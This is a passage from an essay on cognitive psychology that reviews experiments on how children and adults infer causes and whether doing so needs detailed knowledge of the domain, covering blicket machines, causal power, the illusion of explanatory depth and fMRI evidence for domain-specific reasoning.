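Schulz and colleagues also built a Bayesian model of the task, in which the prior probability of causing stomach aches was 0.4 for a given food and 0.1 for fear. The model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the answers of the four- and five-year-olds across all the experiments, but the children chose fear less often than the model predicted. If fear isn't a cause, then seven different foods must each have caused a stomach ache, and the prior probability of that is 0.4⁷, or about 0.002. That is far less likely than a single link from fear. The model should therefore give fear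 as the answer about 79% of the time, after allowing for the chance that the last morning's food was also a cause, whereas half of the children chose it. Either the children's belief that fear doesn't cause stomach aches was stronger than the model assumed, or some of them lost track of the evidence.

The model doesn't show that children calculate with Bayes' rule. Schulz and colleagues note that a simpler associative process could produce the same answers if it began with weaker links between domains than within them. Such a process would still need different starting points for different domains, which is what matters for premise 2.

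The children learned that fear or worry can cause a stomach ache, but they didn't conclude that feelings can cause bodily symptoms in general. In a second experiment with 30 children, hearing the rabbit story made them no readier to accept that worry can cause a headache. Of those who had heard it, 36% accepted this, compared with 31% of those who hadn't. A third experiment, with 40 children, added a drink to each morning of the story, so that a child who was guessing would choose fear a third of the time, and 55% chose it. The experimenter then asked why a puppy who was worried about starting school had a sore stomach. After the rabbit story, 70% gave worry or something similar as the reason, compared with 30% without it.

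### What adults ask about and expect

Adults also seem to use what they know to look for causes. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes experiments that Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues published in 1995. Participants could ask questions to find out why something had happened, for example why John had had a traffic accident the day before. They could have asked about covariation, such as whether other people had accidents that night too, but they mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether John was drunk or the car had a fault.

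Ahn and colleagues tested whether a mechanism persuades people only because it implies covariation. For example, the statement that John does not know how to drive implies covariation because people who can't drive have more accidents. One group rated how strong a covariation this statement implied. A second group heard either the same statement or one about covariation of that strength, namely that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. People were much more inclined to blame the stated cause when the statement gave a mechanism.

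Knowledge of mechanisms also changes how people use other clues, such as timing. Normally, the longer the delay between two events, the less likely people are to think that one caused the other. Buehner and a colleague reversed this with a ball that rolled down a hidden ramp. When people believed the ramp was shallow, so that the ball would take a long time, a longer delay made them more willing to see a causal connection. People thus adjust even a seemingly domain-general rule, that causes come shortly before their effects, to fit what they know about the process.

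People may also add variables that nobody has mentioned. Suppose smoking causes both lung damage and money problems. Once people know that Lisa smokes, they correctly treat her money problems as irrelevant to whether her lungs are damaged. But if the second effect is damage to her blood vessels, learning that she has it makes them think lung damage is more likely. They seem to assume that smoking damages cells, and that the damaged cells cause both problems. If so, they have added a variable, cell damage, from their knowledge of the body.

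These findings support premise 2 for topics the participants already knew something about, such as cars, ramps and smoking. People who ask whether the driver was drunk already know that drinking causes accidents. With an unfamiliar machine, they would not have a specific cause in mind to ask about, and might well ask about covariation instead.

Adults, too, have different expectations about the causes of physical and psychological events. Eighteen Americans read short descriptions of events such as a house burning down or a teacher becoming depressed. On a scale from 0 to 100, they estimated how many specific things had probably caused each one. The average was 28 for physical events and 49 for psychological ones. Their estimates of how many effects would follow were almost the same, at 39 and 38, so they weren't just giving higher numbers for anything to do with people. The difference in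 causes remained when the scale ran from 0 to 10, and when people who didn't know the study's purpose wrote the descriptions. When 33 people listed the causes themselves, they gave an average of 2.5 for physical events and 3.7 for psychological ones. In a separate test, 42 people chose between a diagram of a single chain of causes and a diagram of several causes acting together. They chose the single chain 65% of the time for physical events and 39% of the time for psychological ones.

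Depression may simply have more causes than a house fire, so to test whether the domain itself makes a difference, the experimenters described the same ten conditions, including anxiety and low self-esteem, either as purely physical processes in the brain or as psychological. About half of the 192 participants estimated the number of causes, and the rest estimated the number of effects. The average estimate was 32 causes under the physical description and 40 under the psychological one. People with these expectations would assign higher prior probabilities to graphs with many arrows when they think about minds. But the participants were given no data to learn from, so the experiment didn't measure how much these expectations affect what people learn.

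### Brain activity during causal inference

If a single mechanism handles all causal inference, some part of the brain should become more active whenever people infer a cause, whatever the topic. If causal knowledge is built into separate systems for separate domains, the active region should change with the topic. *Causal inferencing relies on domain-specific systems* (Hauptman and Bedny, 2024) sets out these two predictions. Their full report is *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025).

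Twenty adults who had graduate degrees or were working towards them read two-sentence stories in a scanner that tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In the illness stories, someone might sit near sneezing passengers on the subway and then have COVID. In the mechanical stories, someone might drop everything on the subway and then have a shattered phone. Two sets of unconnected stories combined the first sentence of one kind with the second sentence of the other, so that a woman dropped her things and then had COVID. All the stories were about people, and the four sets matched in length, word frequency and grammatical complexity. A separate group of 26 people judged the illness and mechanical stories to be equally causal, and much more so than the unconnected ones.

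Participants in the scanner were asked to spot occasional magical stories, such as one in which a woman acquires a cucumber nose, and they were right 98% of the time. The task kept them reading for meaning without asking them to judge causes, so any causal inference they made was spontaneous.

The precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, was more active during the illness stories than during either the mechanical or the unconnected stories. Earlier studies had linked it to thinking about people and animals. The mechanical stories produced more activity than the others in a region on the underside of the brain that earlier studies had linked to thinking about places. Reasoning about what somebody believes activated a separate part of the precuneus, next to the one that responded to the illness stories.

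No brain region responded more to both kinds of causal story than to the unconnected ones. Language areas responded more to the unconnected stories, and areas involved in logical reasoning showed a weak tendency in the same direction.

One reviewer, whose comments the journal eLife published with the paper, doubted the test for a shared brain region. The test pooled the two kinds of causal story and compared them with the pooled unconnected stories, so one kind alone could have produced a result. The reviewer asked whether activity in any region distinguished each kind of causal story from at least one kind of unconnected story. Hauptman and Bedny replied that choosing regions with the pooled comparison and then testing them again on the same data would be circular. Instead, they searched the whole brain for each comparison separately and found no region whose activity showed all of the distinctions.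 The reviewer still considered the objection unresolved, while another reviewer had no major concerns left.

The outcome partly depends on how strict the test is. In regions that the researchers had selected in other ways, activity patterns in the left precuneus distinguished both illness and mechanical stories from one of the unconnected sets. Patterns in the logic areas distinguished each kind of story from a different unconnected set. These results would satisfy the reviewer's criterion but not Hauptman and Bedny's, which requires success in every comparison. They are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, though, because this kind of analysis can distinguish two conditions just because a region is more active in one than in the other. The precuneus was most active during the illness stories and least active during the mechanical ones. Its activity could therefore differ from the unconnected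 condition in both cases even if it did not serve the same function in both.

Some studies do report a brain region shared across domains. *Causal reasoning in language depends on domain-specific semantic networks* (Hauptman and Bedny, 2023), a conference poster on ten participants, reported more activity for illness and mechanical stories together than for unconnected ones in the supramarginal and angular gyri, which lie towards the back and side of the brain. With twenty participants, the researchers no longer found a shared region. Gina Kuperberg and colleagues (2006) had people rate how closely the sentences of short stories were causally related, and found stronger responses to related stories in language areas on the left side of the brain. In 2023 another group proposed a general "causal engine" in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Hauptman and Bedny object that in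 many earlier studies the causal items were harder or differed in their language, so some of the extra activity may reflect effort or reading.

Hauptman and Bedny's own comparison could err in the other direction and miss a general mechanism for finding causes. Someone who reads that a woman dropped her things and now has COVID may well search for a connection. If a general mechanism carries out that search, it will be at least as active during unconnected stories as during causal ones, and subtracting one from the other will hide it. People did take longer over the unconnected stories (about 5.3 seconds, against 4.7 for the illness stories). Parts of the prefrontal cortex were also more active for one set of unconnected stories. They think this activity probably reflects general difficulty, but mention an effortful search for causes as another possibility.

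With only twenty participants, the study could also have missed a small shared response. Even if different regions handle different domains, they might work in the same way. The evidence that reasoning about illness and mechanical breakdown involves different regions is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing is shared.

The stories also required only causal knowledge that the readers already had, such as that COVID spreads from person to person and that phones break when they fall. Hauptman and Bedny say that discovering new causes, such as which blocks set off a blicket machine, may depend partly on general mechanisms. Their experiment is good evidence that people store causal knowledge by domain, and so it supports much of premise 2. It didn't test premise 3, which is about what people can work out without such knowledge.

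### Conflicting knowledge and missing knowledge

The experiments with children don't test premise 3 directly either. The preschoolers were slow to blame fear because they thought stomach aches were more likely to have another cause, which is different from having no belief. In the table of stomach aches, the child with no preference between food and worry learned fastest, reaching 0.80 after one day.

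This child already knew that there were only two candidates, and a learner who knows less than that needs more data. In the laboratory example, a person with the theory has 16 models to consider and a person without it has 543. Suppose all the models start out equally probable and each observation favours the right one by 4 to 1 over every other. With the theory, the right model becomes more probable than all its rivals together after two observations. Without the theory, this still happens, but it takes five.

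With actual data, some candidate causal models fit every possible observation equally well, as with the barometer and the storms, and choosing between them requires an intervention or another assumption. But premise 1 already covers that, and the assumption may be general rather than specific to the domain.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe a similar trade-off in people. When people know little about how a cause might work, they typically need tens of observations to become confident. With a simple physical device they need only a handful, and when one object strikes another they may see the causal connection after a single event. People who know little about a domain still learn, but slowly, which suggests that domain knowledge is not necessary for causal reasoning.

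Cheng went further in 1997, arguing that people can learn causes independently of what they already know, because in numerous experiments the influence of such knowledge had been small enough to ignore. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reply that most of these experiments offered people only plausible causes, such as rays that might cause mutations, so knowledge of the domain favoured all the candidates equally and had no visible influence. This is a fair objection to the claim that prior knowledge plays no part, but it doesn't support premise 3, because knowing that rays might cause mutations is far from having a detailed model of how they do it. Likewise, the preschoolers didn't need to know how a plant makes skin itch to work out that the cattails were the cause.

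## How detailed people's causal models are

Adults often don't know how the things they use every day work. Whether this counts against the strong claim, which requires a detailed model of the domain, depends on what "detailed" means. A reasonable standard is that a detailed model includes the main steps between a cause and its effect, so that someone who has it can say what would happen if one of them failed. Someone with a detailed model of a flush toilet, for example, knows what happens if the float sticks, while someone with a rough model knows only that pressing the handle empties the bowl. A detailed model doesn't have to be complete, because even scientific explanations always leave something out, as Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*.

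### Trying to explain a zipper

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people understand familiar devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations for four of these and rated their understanding again. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave further ratings.

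People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and researchers have since found it in experts and children. People are much better at judging their knowledge of other things, such as Johnson and Ahn's examples of the capital of England, a recipe for cookies and the plot of *Good Will Hunting*, though they are somewhat overconfident about those too. With devices, people may be confusing knowing how to use them with knowing how they work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves.

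A fall in self-ratings is only indirect evidence of what people know. In three studies, Meyers and colleagues (2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*) found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Some of the fall seems to be a general loss of confidence, so we can't use its size to work out how many steps are missing from a person's model of a zipper.

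Drawings are more direct evidence. *Causal reasoning without mechanism* (Dündar-Coecke, Goldin and Sloman, 2022) cites Rebecca Lawson's finding that even experienced cyclists can't reliably draw the mechanism that makes a bicycle work. Yet cyclists know that pedalling harder speeds the bicycle up and that letting air out of the tyres slows it down. These are correct predictions about interventions, so cyclists have a causal model of the bicycle, though many of its steps are missing. A defender of the strong claim could reply that cyclists can reason only as far as their model goes. Even if so, a rough model is enough for a good deal of causal reasoning.

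### Guessing the type of mechanism

Dündar-Coecke and colleagues propose that people who don't know a mechanism still guess what type it is, and expect causes and effects to be of the same type. They call this the domain-matching heuristic. Someone who thinks a phone works electromagnetically will expect it to be affected by a metal case, but not by the case's colour.

To find out which types people use, the researchers had 50 adults sort 42 devices into groups. The 14 who sorted by how the devices work produced three broad clusters, roughly mechanical, chemical and electrical. The researchers partly chose the number three, since these participants made about twelve groups each on average, and the analysis merged them.

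Other participants then heard about imaginary machines that changed the shape, colour or temperature of objects. They ranked three possible causes: physical pressure, a chemical reaction and an electrical current. A separate group heard the cause and ranked the effects. If people had chosen at random, a third of their first choices would have matched the type.

| Type | Adults choosing a cause | Children aged 8 to 17 choosing a cause | Adults choosing an effect |
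|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (pressure, shape) | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| Chemical (reaction, colour) | 88% | 76% | 69% |
| Electromagnetic (current, temperature) | 53% | 69% | 71% |

The heuristic can also mislead. When asked why a house caught fire, 67% of the children blamed a wool sweater near a lit fireplace, and the rest blamed an air conditioner plugged into an extension cord. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues classed the fire and the sweater as chemical and the cord as electromagnetic. But extension cords often start fires, and wool resists burning. The children heard nine such stories. In seven, a clear majority chose the cause in the same category as the effect, and in the other two they split about evenly. Adults given a larger set of stories also preferred matching causes, although other people had rated the mismatched ones as more likely to occur.

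Some of these questions don't require any idea of a mechanism's type. When a square block wouldn't go into a round hole, 97% of the children blamed its size rather than its colour, but they could have learned this from handling blocks. A final experiment dealt with part of this problem by keeping the causes the same and changing the effect. In one item, a sweater had either lost its colour or got holes in it after its owner treated a stain with bleach or steel wool. Across all the items, adults chose the matching cause 63% of the time, so they weren't simply favouring whichever cause was more common or more powerful. But they could have known from experience that bleach removes colour and steel wool tears threads. People can clearly choose between causes with very little knowledge of mechanisms, but it is less clear whether they use general types or a collection of particular facts.

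### Details that people leave out

People also leave out details they have had every chance to learn. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, two of which first appeared in a 2023 conference paper by Steven Shin and Tobias Gerstenberg.

In one experiment, adults saw a black or white cube or cylinder on a blicket machine and guessed whether the machine was on. For most of them, the answer depended only on the object's shape or only on its colour. After 16 rounds, about four in five could pick out all the blickets. The researchers then unexpectedly asked which object they had just seen. 45% answered correctly, while 30% chose the object that matched it only in the relevant feature. If all cubes were blickets, for instance, they might have seen a black cube and remembered a white one. Among people who had done only two rounds, too few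 for most of them to learn the rule, 15% made this mistake and a larger share answered correctly. In both of the 16-round groups, people who made mistakes tended to get the relevant feature right, but the tendency was statistically significant in only one group.

The next experiment used a cube that slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions, two on each side of a finish line. Where it stopped depended on the friction of the cube and of the ramp, which their colours indicated. But participants had to predict only whether the cube would cross the line, and one of the two colours was enough for that. When the researchers later asked for the exact position, participants rarely put the cube on the wrong side of the line, but they often confused the two positions on the same side, although they had seen every combination of colours four times. Another group saw essentially the same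 videos with the finish line one position further along, and made different mistakes.

So far, people might have learned only that a certain colour goes with a certain result, without any causal model. The last experiment tested this by showing only where the cube started and where it ended up, which was always to the right of the ramp. For half the participants the ramp sloped down to the right, so the cube could simply have slid. For the rest it sloped down to the left, so something must have moved the cube uphill. Both groups learned to predict equally well whether it would cross the line. They then predicted where cubes would go with the ramp facing each way, and the researchers checked which explanation fitted all of a person's answers:

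| Explanation that fits the answers | Ramp had sloped down to the right | Ramp had sloped down to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes slide down ramps | 95 people | 7 people |
| Something pushes cubes towards the finish line | 6 people | 27 people |
| Ramps push cubes uphill | 0 people | 45 people |
| None of these | 19 people | 40 people |

A rival model that only linked visible features to results predicted that turning the ramp round would produce mirror-image answers in both groups. It was right about the people who had seen the cube on the downhill side, but the others disagreed about which way it would go. This is fairly good evidence that many people had inferred a hidden cause, but it isn't overwhelming, because the two models fitted the answers about equally well overall (correlations of 0.97 and 0.96), although the causal model used 7 adjustable parameters and its rival used 16. The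 researchers also wrote the three explanations themselves, and a third of the people who had seen the uphill ramp fitted none of them.

The models people built here were very sparse. Someone who thought the ramp pushed the cube had no idea how a ramp could do that, but could still predict what would happen if the ramp faced the other way.

### Simulation and incomplete information

Some psychologists think people have much more detailed models, at least of moving objects. On this view, we judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running something like a computer game's physics engine in our heads. To imitate these judgments, researchers take the program that drew the tower, add some uncertainty about where each block is, and run it many times. The results match people's answers well. But as Shin and colleagues point out, such a program needs an exact size, position, mass and friction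 for every object, and people are unlikely to represent all of that.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus made this objection in 2016, arguing that people reason about the physical world from very incomplete information, often without a generative model (one that can produce the whole course of events). If a friend says that she locked her keys in a suitcase and took it to Rome, we know that the keys went to Rome, but not what shape the suitcase was, where in it the keys were or how she travelled. To simulate the journey, we would have to invent these details.

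Defenders of simulation reply that people may simulate only the objects that matter, or one event at a time. An experiment that Johnson and Ahn describe fits this reply. People saw diagrams of ropes and pulleys and worked out which way a given pulley would turn. How long they took depended on the number of parts between the rope and that pulley, which suggests that they went through the parts one by one.

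Other results are harder to reconcile with simulation. Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner asked people how variables such as air temperature, evaporation and air pressure affect one another in a closed room containing a pan of water. People very often said that one variable would change a second and that the second would change a third, but that the first would not change the third. Someone who simulated the whole room should not give such answers, even with mistaken physics. Johnson and Ahn found something similar with everyday events. People agreed that a glass of wine made Brad fall asleep and that falling asleep made him dream, but denied that the wine made him dream. Yet when Carl studied, learned the material and got a perfect score, they accepted that studying led to the score, although the individual links in the two chains were equally strong. Johnson and Ahn conclude that people store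 causal knowledge in separate clusters and don't always connect them.

Someone who simulated each pair of variables separately could also give inconsistent answers about the room. Partial simulation can therefore explain most of these findings, but only if it leaves out much of the detail that the strong claim requires. The findings are less of a problem for the moderate claim, because a causal model can be as coarse as the one of the gas grill, which includes no shapes or positions. Even so, the inference about the keys seems to need only a general rule about objects, that closed containers keep their contents, and knowing that rule hardly amounts to having a model of suitcases.

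### Relying on what others know

People can manage with so little detail partly because somebody else usually knows it. Johnson and Ahn describe part of our knowledge of mechanisms as a placeholder, a belief that some mechanism exists without any account of what it is. Most people who wash their hands to avoid illness couldn't explain how soap works, but they assume there is an explanation. Even children have some understanding of what different experts know and which subjects are complicated enough to have experts.

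Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that individuals can't have well-worked-out theories of how the world works, and that professional scientists may not differ much. He thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. This reliance on others may also contribute to the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

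The strong claim is hard to defend even if the detailed model can be in someone else's head. A driver whose car won't start can rely on a mechanic's model, but the driver first needs a rough model of their own to suspect the car and not the key or the fuel. Sometimes nobody has a detailed model. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump in 1854, decades before most doctors accepted that a bacterium caused the disease.

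### When a sketch counts as a model

The strong claim is therefore false if "detailed" means knowing the main steps between cause and effect. The moderate claim, that people need only a rough sketch of the domain, fits the evidence much better. But these experiments don't show that people need even a sketch, because all the participants had one. They already knew that things slide down slopes and that machines respond to what people put on them. So the minimal claim, that general assumptions can be enough, could still be right.

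The moderate claim could also become impossible to refute. If "something pushes the cube" counts as a model of the domain, then anyone who reasons about a cause has a model of its domain, and the claim that they need one is true by definition. To avoid this, an experimenter has to say in advance what the sketch must contain, such as which things can be causes and whether one cause is enough to produce the effect, and check who knows this before showing anyone the evidence. If people who don't know it learn the causes anyway, the moderate claim is wrong about that domain.

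## Learning causes in unfamiliar settings

Premise 3 is that people's causal reasoning fails when they lack knowledge of the domain. To test it, psychologists invent causes that nobody can have a detailed model of, such as fictitious viruses, proteins and machines, and see what people learn about them.

### Contingency and causal power

The simplest evidence about a possible cause is how often the effect occurs with it and without it. Psychologists call the difference between the two rates the contingency. If c means that the cause is present and e that the effect occurs, then:

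contingency = P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

Suppose some rays may cause viruses to mutate. If mutations occur in 75% of the dishes exposed to the rays and 50% of the others, the contingency is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the rates are 25% and zero. But Patricia Cheng argues that the rays are stronger if half the dishes mutate anyway. Out of eight exposed dishes, four would then have mutated without the rays, so the rays had only four left to change, and they changed two of them. If no dish mutates without the rays, they had all eight to change and still changed only two. Cheng's measure, causal power, therefore divides the contingency by the proportion of cases that the cause could have changed:

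causal power = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [1 − P(e | not c)]

This gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 when half the dishes mutate anyway and 0.25/1 = 0.25 when none do. The formula follows from the rule for combining causes in the earlier gene example, where a gene was active with probability 0.2 without a chemical and 0.6 with it, so the chemical's own strength was (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. The formula works only if the other causes are equally common with and without c and act independently of it.

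Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in *From Covariation to Causation*, report the full results of the experiment with rays and viruses. For each virus, 52 students saw the records of 16 dishes one at a time, then rated how strongly the rays caused mutation, from 0 to 100. These are seven of the fifteen combinations:

| Mutated with rays | Mutated without rays | Contingency | Causal power | Average rating |
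|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 34 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 46 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 47 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 58 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 89 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The top four rows have the same contingency, but their ratings rise with causal power, so contingency alone can't explain them. Causal power alone can't explain the ratings either, because it is 1 in both the fourth and fifth rows, where the ratings are 58 and 89. Neither measure explains the last two rows, where both are zero but the ratings differ. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) calculated in *Structure and strength in causal induction* that the two measures fit the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.889 for contingency and 0.881 for causal power.

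They think both measures leave something out. Asking how strong a cause is differs from asking whether it has any effect, and with only 16 dishes people may partly have been rating how sure they were that the rays did anything. Buehner and colleagues point out that the question "How strongly do the rays cause mutation?" is also ambiguous. It could mean how much difference the rays make among these dishes, which is the contingency, or how much they would make if nothing else caused mutations, which is the causal power. When they sorted the students by their pattern of answers, 33 mostly followed causal power and 19 mostly followed contingency.

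They then ran another experiment with a clearer question. Fifty-one students read about allergy medicines that might cause or prevent headaches, and saw all 72 patients in each study on one screen. They estimated how many of 100 people without headaches would get one after taking the medicine, or how many of 100 people with headaches would stop having them. In all ten studies, the median answer exactly matched the causal power. When a medicine made no difference, nearly everybody said so, whether headaches were rare or common. The experiment changed the question, the display and the instructions at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. It also hasn't settled which formula people use. A meta-analysis, *Models of covariation-based causal judgment* (2007), found that the best-fitting model was one in which people compare the amounts of evidence for and against a cause.

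People also seem to notice when data are uninformative. In another part of the first experiment, 57 students judged whether vaccines prevented a disease in rats. When every rat fell ill, vaccinated or not, they gave the vaccine an average rating of 9. When no rat fell ill, the contingency was also zero, but the average was 45 and the answers varied widely. This makes sense, because nobody can tell whether a vaccine works if no rat would have caught the disease without it. The students couldn't answer "I don't know", so many may have chosen a number near the middle or guessed.

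None of these people knew how the rays might change a virus or how the medicines might act on the head. They could still tell strong causes from weak ones, and they did so accurately when the question was clear. This is evidence against the strong claim, at least when someone has already named a possible cause and its effect.

### Expecting a cause to work the same way elsewhere

People who learn how strong a cause is in one setting usually want to use that knowledge in another, where other causes may be present. Cheng proposes that people start by assuming causal invariance, which means that a cause acts the same way whatever other causes are present. In *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration*, Park, McGillivray and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make this assumption even without learning it from experience in the domain.

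The assumption's predictions depend on the kind of effect. If two lamps each give 1,000 lumens and neither affects the other, together they give 2,000. But if the effect either happens or doesn't, the probabilities don't add. Two independent causes that each produce an illness with probability 0.75 together produce it with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.94.

In one experiment, 48 students learned about a patient's allergic reactions, which appeared as red dots on his face. For half of them, the number of dots rose with the amount of ragweed pollen. For the others, there were either no dots or seven. Both groups then saw that the patient got seven dots from one food, and also seven when he ate it with a second food. If reactions come in degrees, a second harmful food should have added dots, so it is probably harmless. If a reaction either happens or doesn't, the second food could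 be harmful without adding any. The students who had seen reactions of different sizes put the chance that the second food would cause a reaction by itself at 27 out of 100, compared with 40 for the others. Both groups knew the same things about food and allergies, so this knowledge can't explain the difference. But the groups were small, and the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

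A second experiment used invented proteins called endomins. Students saw that 75% of patients with endomin R had high blood pressure, and so did 75% of patients with endomin S. Before seeing any patients with both, they estimated that 90% of such patients would have high blood pressure, close to the 94% that invariance predicts. Then they learned that the rate among patients with both was only 75%. The researchers had told them that any surprises would mean errors in the earlier records, and they lowered their estimates for each protein alone from about 77% to 68%. In another version, every patient with either protein had high blood pressure, and so did every patient with both. Invariance predicts this result, and the students didn't change their estimates. A model in which people add the strengths of the two causes predicts that they would have lowered their estimates.

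The students who lowered their estimates didn't lower them enough, though. A rate of 75% for both proteins together implies a rate of 50% for each alone. So they seem to have recognized which results should surprise them without working out the consequences exactly.

In *Analytic Causal Knowledge for Constructing Useable Empirical Causal Knowledge*, Cheng, Sandhofer and Liljeholm (2022) tested the same hypothesis with preschoolers. They describe knowledge of invariance as domain-general and as something people need before they can build useful knowledge of any particular domain, which is almost the reverse of premise 3.

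Waldmann (2007) disagrees that there is one correct way to combine causes. Someone who knows how peanuts and broccoli each affect their stomach will have a hunch about the effect of eating both, but any rule for combining the two effects is possible. This view fits the earlier experiment with yellow and blue drinks, in which people's predictions for a mixture depended on how they thought the drinks worked. Park and colleagues can accept that causes often interact, because they claim only that people begin by expecting no interaction and treat a failure of that expectation as a sign that they have misunderstood the cause. Domain knowledge can then improve on this general assumption, but people can start learning without it.

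### Blickets, biology and psychology

Psychologists designed the blicket machine, which the experimenter controls with a hidden switch, to test children on something they know little about. Sobel and Legare (2014), in *Causal learning in children*, describe an experiment by Alison Gopnik and David Sobel with three- and four-year-olds. Block A set off the machine by itself, and block B did not. Then the two blocks together set it off twice. The machine had lit up two of the three times B was on it, but the children said that only A was a blicket. In a comparison condition, B was alone on the machine all three times and set it off twice, and the children were likely to call B a blicket too.

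The machine lit up equally often with B on it in both conditions, so the children weren't just counting how often that happened. They took into account that A was there whenever B seemed to work. This is the same kind of reasoning as noticing that, at any given air pressure, storms are equally common whatever the barometer reads. Adults need statistics to do this with storms, but the blocks are simple enough for a child to do it after a few trials.

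In *Causal learning across domains*, Schulz and Gopnik found that preschoolers can also make such inferences in biology and psychology. In biology, the children also handled a more complicated pattern. In a further experiment, they used what they had seen in each domain to devise their own interventions. This is harder than predicting what will happen next, because they had to work out what their own action would change.

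Children already know a lot about living things and minds, so these results show more about whether the same reasoning works in several domains than about reasoning without any domain knowledge. They count against the idea that each domain needs its own way of learning causes. The blicket machine is the better test of premise 3, because children have few expectations about what sets it off.

Children who can make a causal inference in one setting may fail to make it in another, even when the logic is the same. In *Of Blickets, Butterflies, and Baby Dinosaurs*, Weisberg, Choi and Sobel (2020) studied diagnostic inference, which is reasoning from an effect back to its causes, in cases where the causes have to act together. Previous work had found that children become able to do this with a machine between the ages of five and eight. In two experiments with 354 children aged four to ten, the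 ability developed similarly for a machine and for a closely matched biological system. But in a third experiment, children struggled with a task that had a parallel structure and different content.

### Expecting few causes and strong ones

Several explanations often fit the same data, even after accounting for all the other causes. Suppose that 75% of patients with two unfamiliar proteins fall ill, that patients with neither stay well, and that nobody has seen a patient with only one. These records fit equally well whether one protein causes the illness with probability 0.75 and the other does nothing, or each independently causes it with probability 0.5, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 is also 0.75.

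A general prior, meaning a preference that applies whatever the subject, can favour one explanation over another. Lu and colleagues (2008) propose that people expect causes to be few and individually strong. Someone with that preference would suspect one protein with a strength of 0.75 before two with a strength of 0.5 each, but would still need more evidence to find out which protein it was. Lu and colleagues added this preference to Cheng's assumption that causes act independently. In several sets of data, the combined model accounted for people's judgments of both how strong a cause was and whether it had any effect.

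Such a preference will sometimes mislead people, since many things have many weak causes. Height, for example, depends on a large number of genes as well as on diet. But contrary to premise 3, the preference gives learners somewhere to start in a domain they know nothing about. People may have learned it in domains they did know, just as children can carry a rule from one blicket machine to the next. If so, it depends on earlier experience, but not on experience in the new domain.

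### Testing one link at a time

With more than two variables, people have to work out a whole pattern of arrows. Three variables have six possible arrows, counting both directions, and each may be present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns if loops are allowed. With five variables there are 2²⁰, or just over a million. Nobody can compare that many patterns in their head, so people need a shortcut.

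*Less is more* describes experiments in which people learned how several variables affected one another while all of them changed in real time. Participants could take hold of a variable, set its value and watch what happened. They were generally good at learning how the variables affected one another. They seemed to attend mainly to what happened during their own interventions and to look for the effects of the variable they were holding. The researchers calculated that this strategy is about as accurate as using all the data, although it ignores almost half of it.

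Gong (2023), in *Causal induction in time*, found something similar with events such as one component of a device setting off another. People could identify causes that produce an event, causes that prevent it, and loops in which two things set each other off. They chose interventions by balancing how much they would learn against how hard the results would be to interpret. They were slightly less accurate than a computer program that considered every possibility, but needed far less calculation.

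The shortcut predictably mistakes indirect causes for direct ones. Suppose turning on the heating warms a room, and the warmth melts some chocolate on the table. Someone who turns on the heating and sees both effects, but considers each pair of things separately, will draw an arrow from the heating to the room, another from the room to the chocolate, and a third, wrong one from the heating directly to the chocolate. They could find the mistake by turning on the heating while keeping the room cool some other way, and seeing that the chocolate stays solid.

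The psychologists Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman called this way of learning local computation, and in several experiments people have inferred the extra arrow. Local computation can also make people miss a real arrow. If A lowers C directly but raises it through B, the two effects may roughly cancel, and someone who looks only at A and C will conclude that A doesn't affect C. Faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel, nearly fails here. Slowing the system down gives people a better chance of seeing that B changes before C. Bob Rehder and colleagues found that this reduced mistakes about indirect effects but increased mistakes overall, because the slower changes contained less information.

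Most experiments of this kind use labels such as A, B and C, so that people can't draw on what they know. *Less is more* also tried real-world labels, such as the number of police and the crime rate. People used their expectations about these things, and those with accurate expectations were less likely to mistake an indirect link for a direct one.

Domain knowledge clearly helps here, in a way that general assumptions might not. Without the labels, and so without that knowledge, people made one particular kind of mistake more often, but they still learned a good deal about A, B and C. If premise 3 were right, they should have learned very little.

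### Mistakes with a given graph

Psychologists can also test how people reason with a causal model they already have, simply by telling them what causes what. People make some standard mistakes even then. (Researchers have since given language models the same kinds of problem.)

One error concerns explaining away. Suppose a car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, but otherwise always starts. Each fault independently has a probability of 0.1. If the car doesn't start, the probability of a flat battery rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the probability of a flat battery should fall back to 0.1, because the empty tank fully explains the problem. People tend to lower their estimate too little, or not at all.

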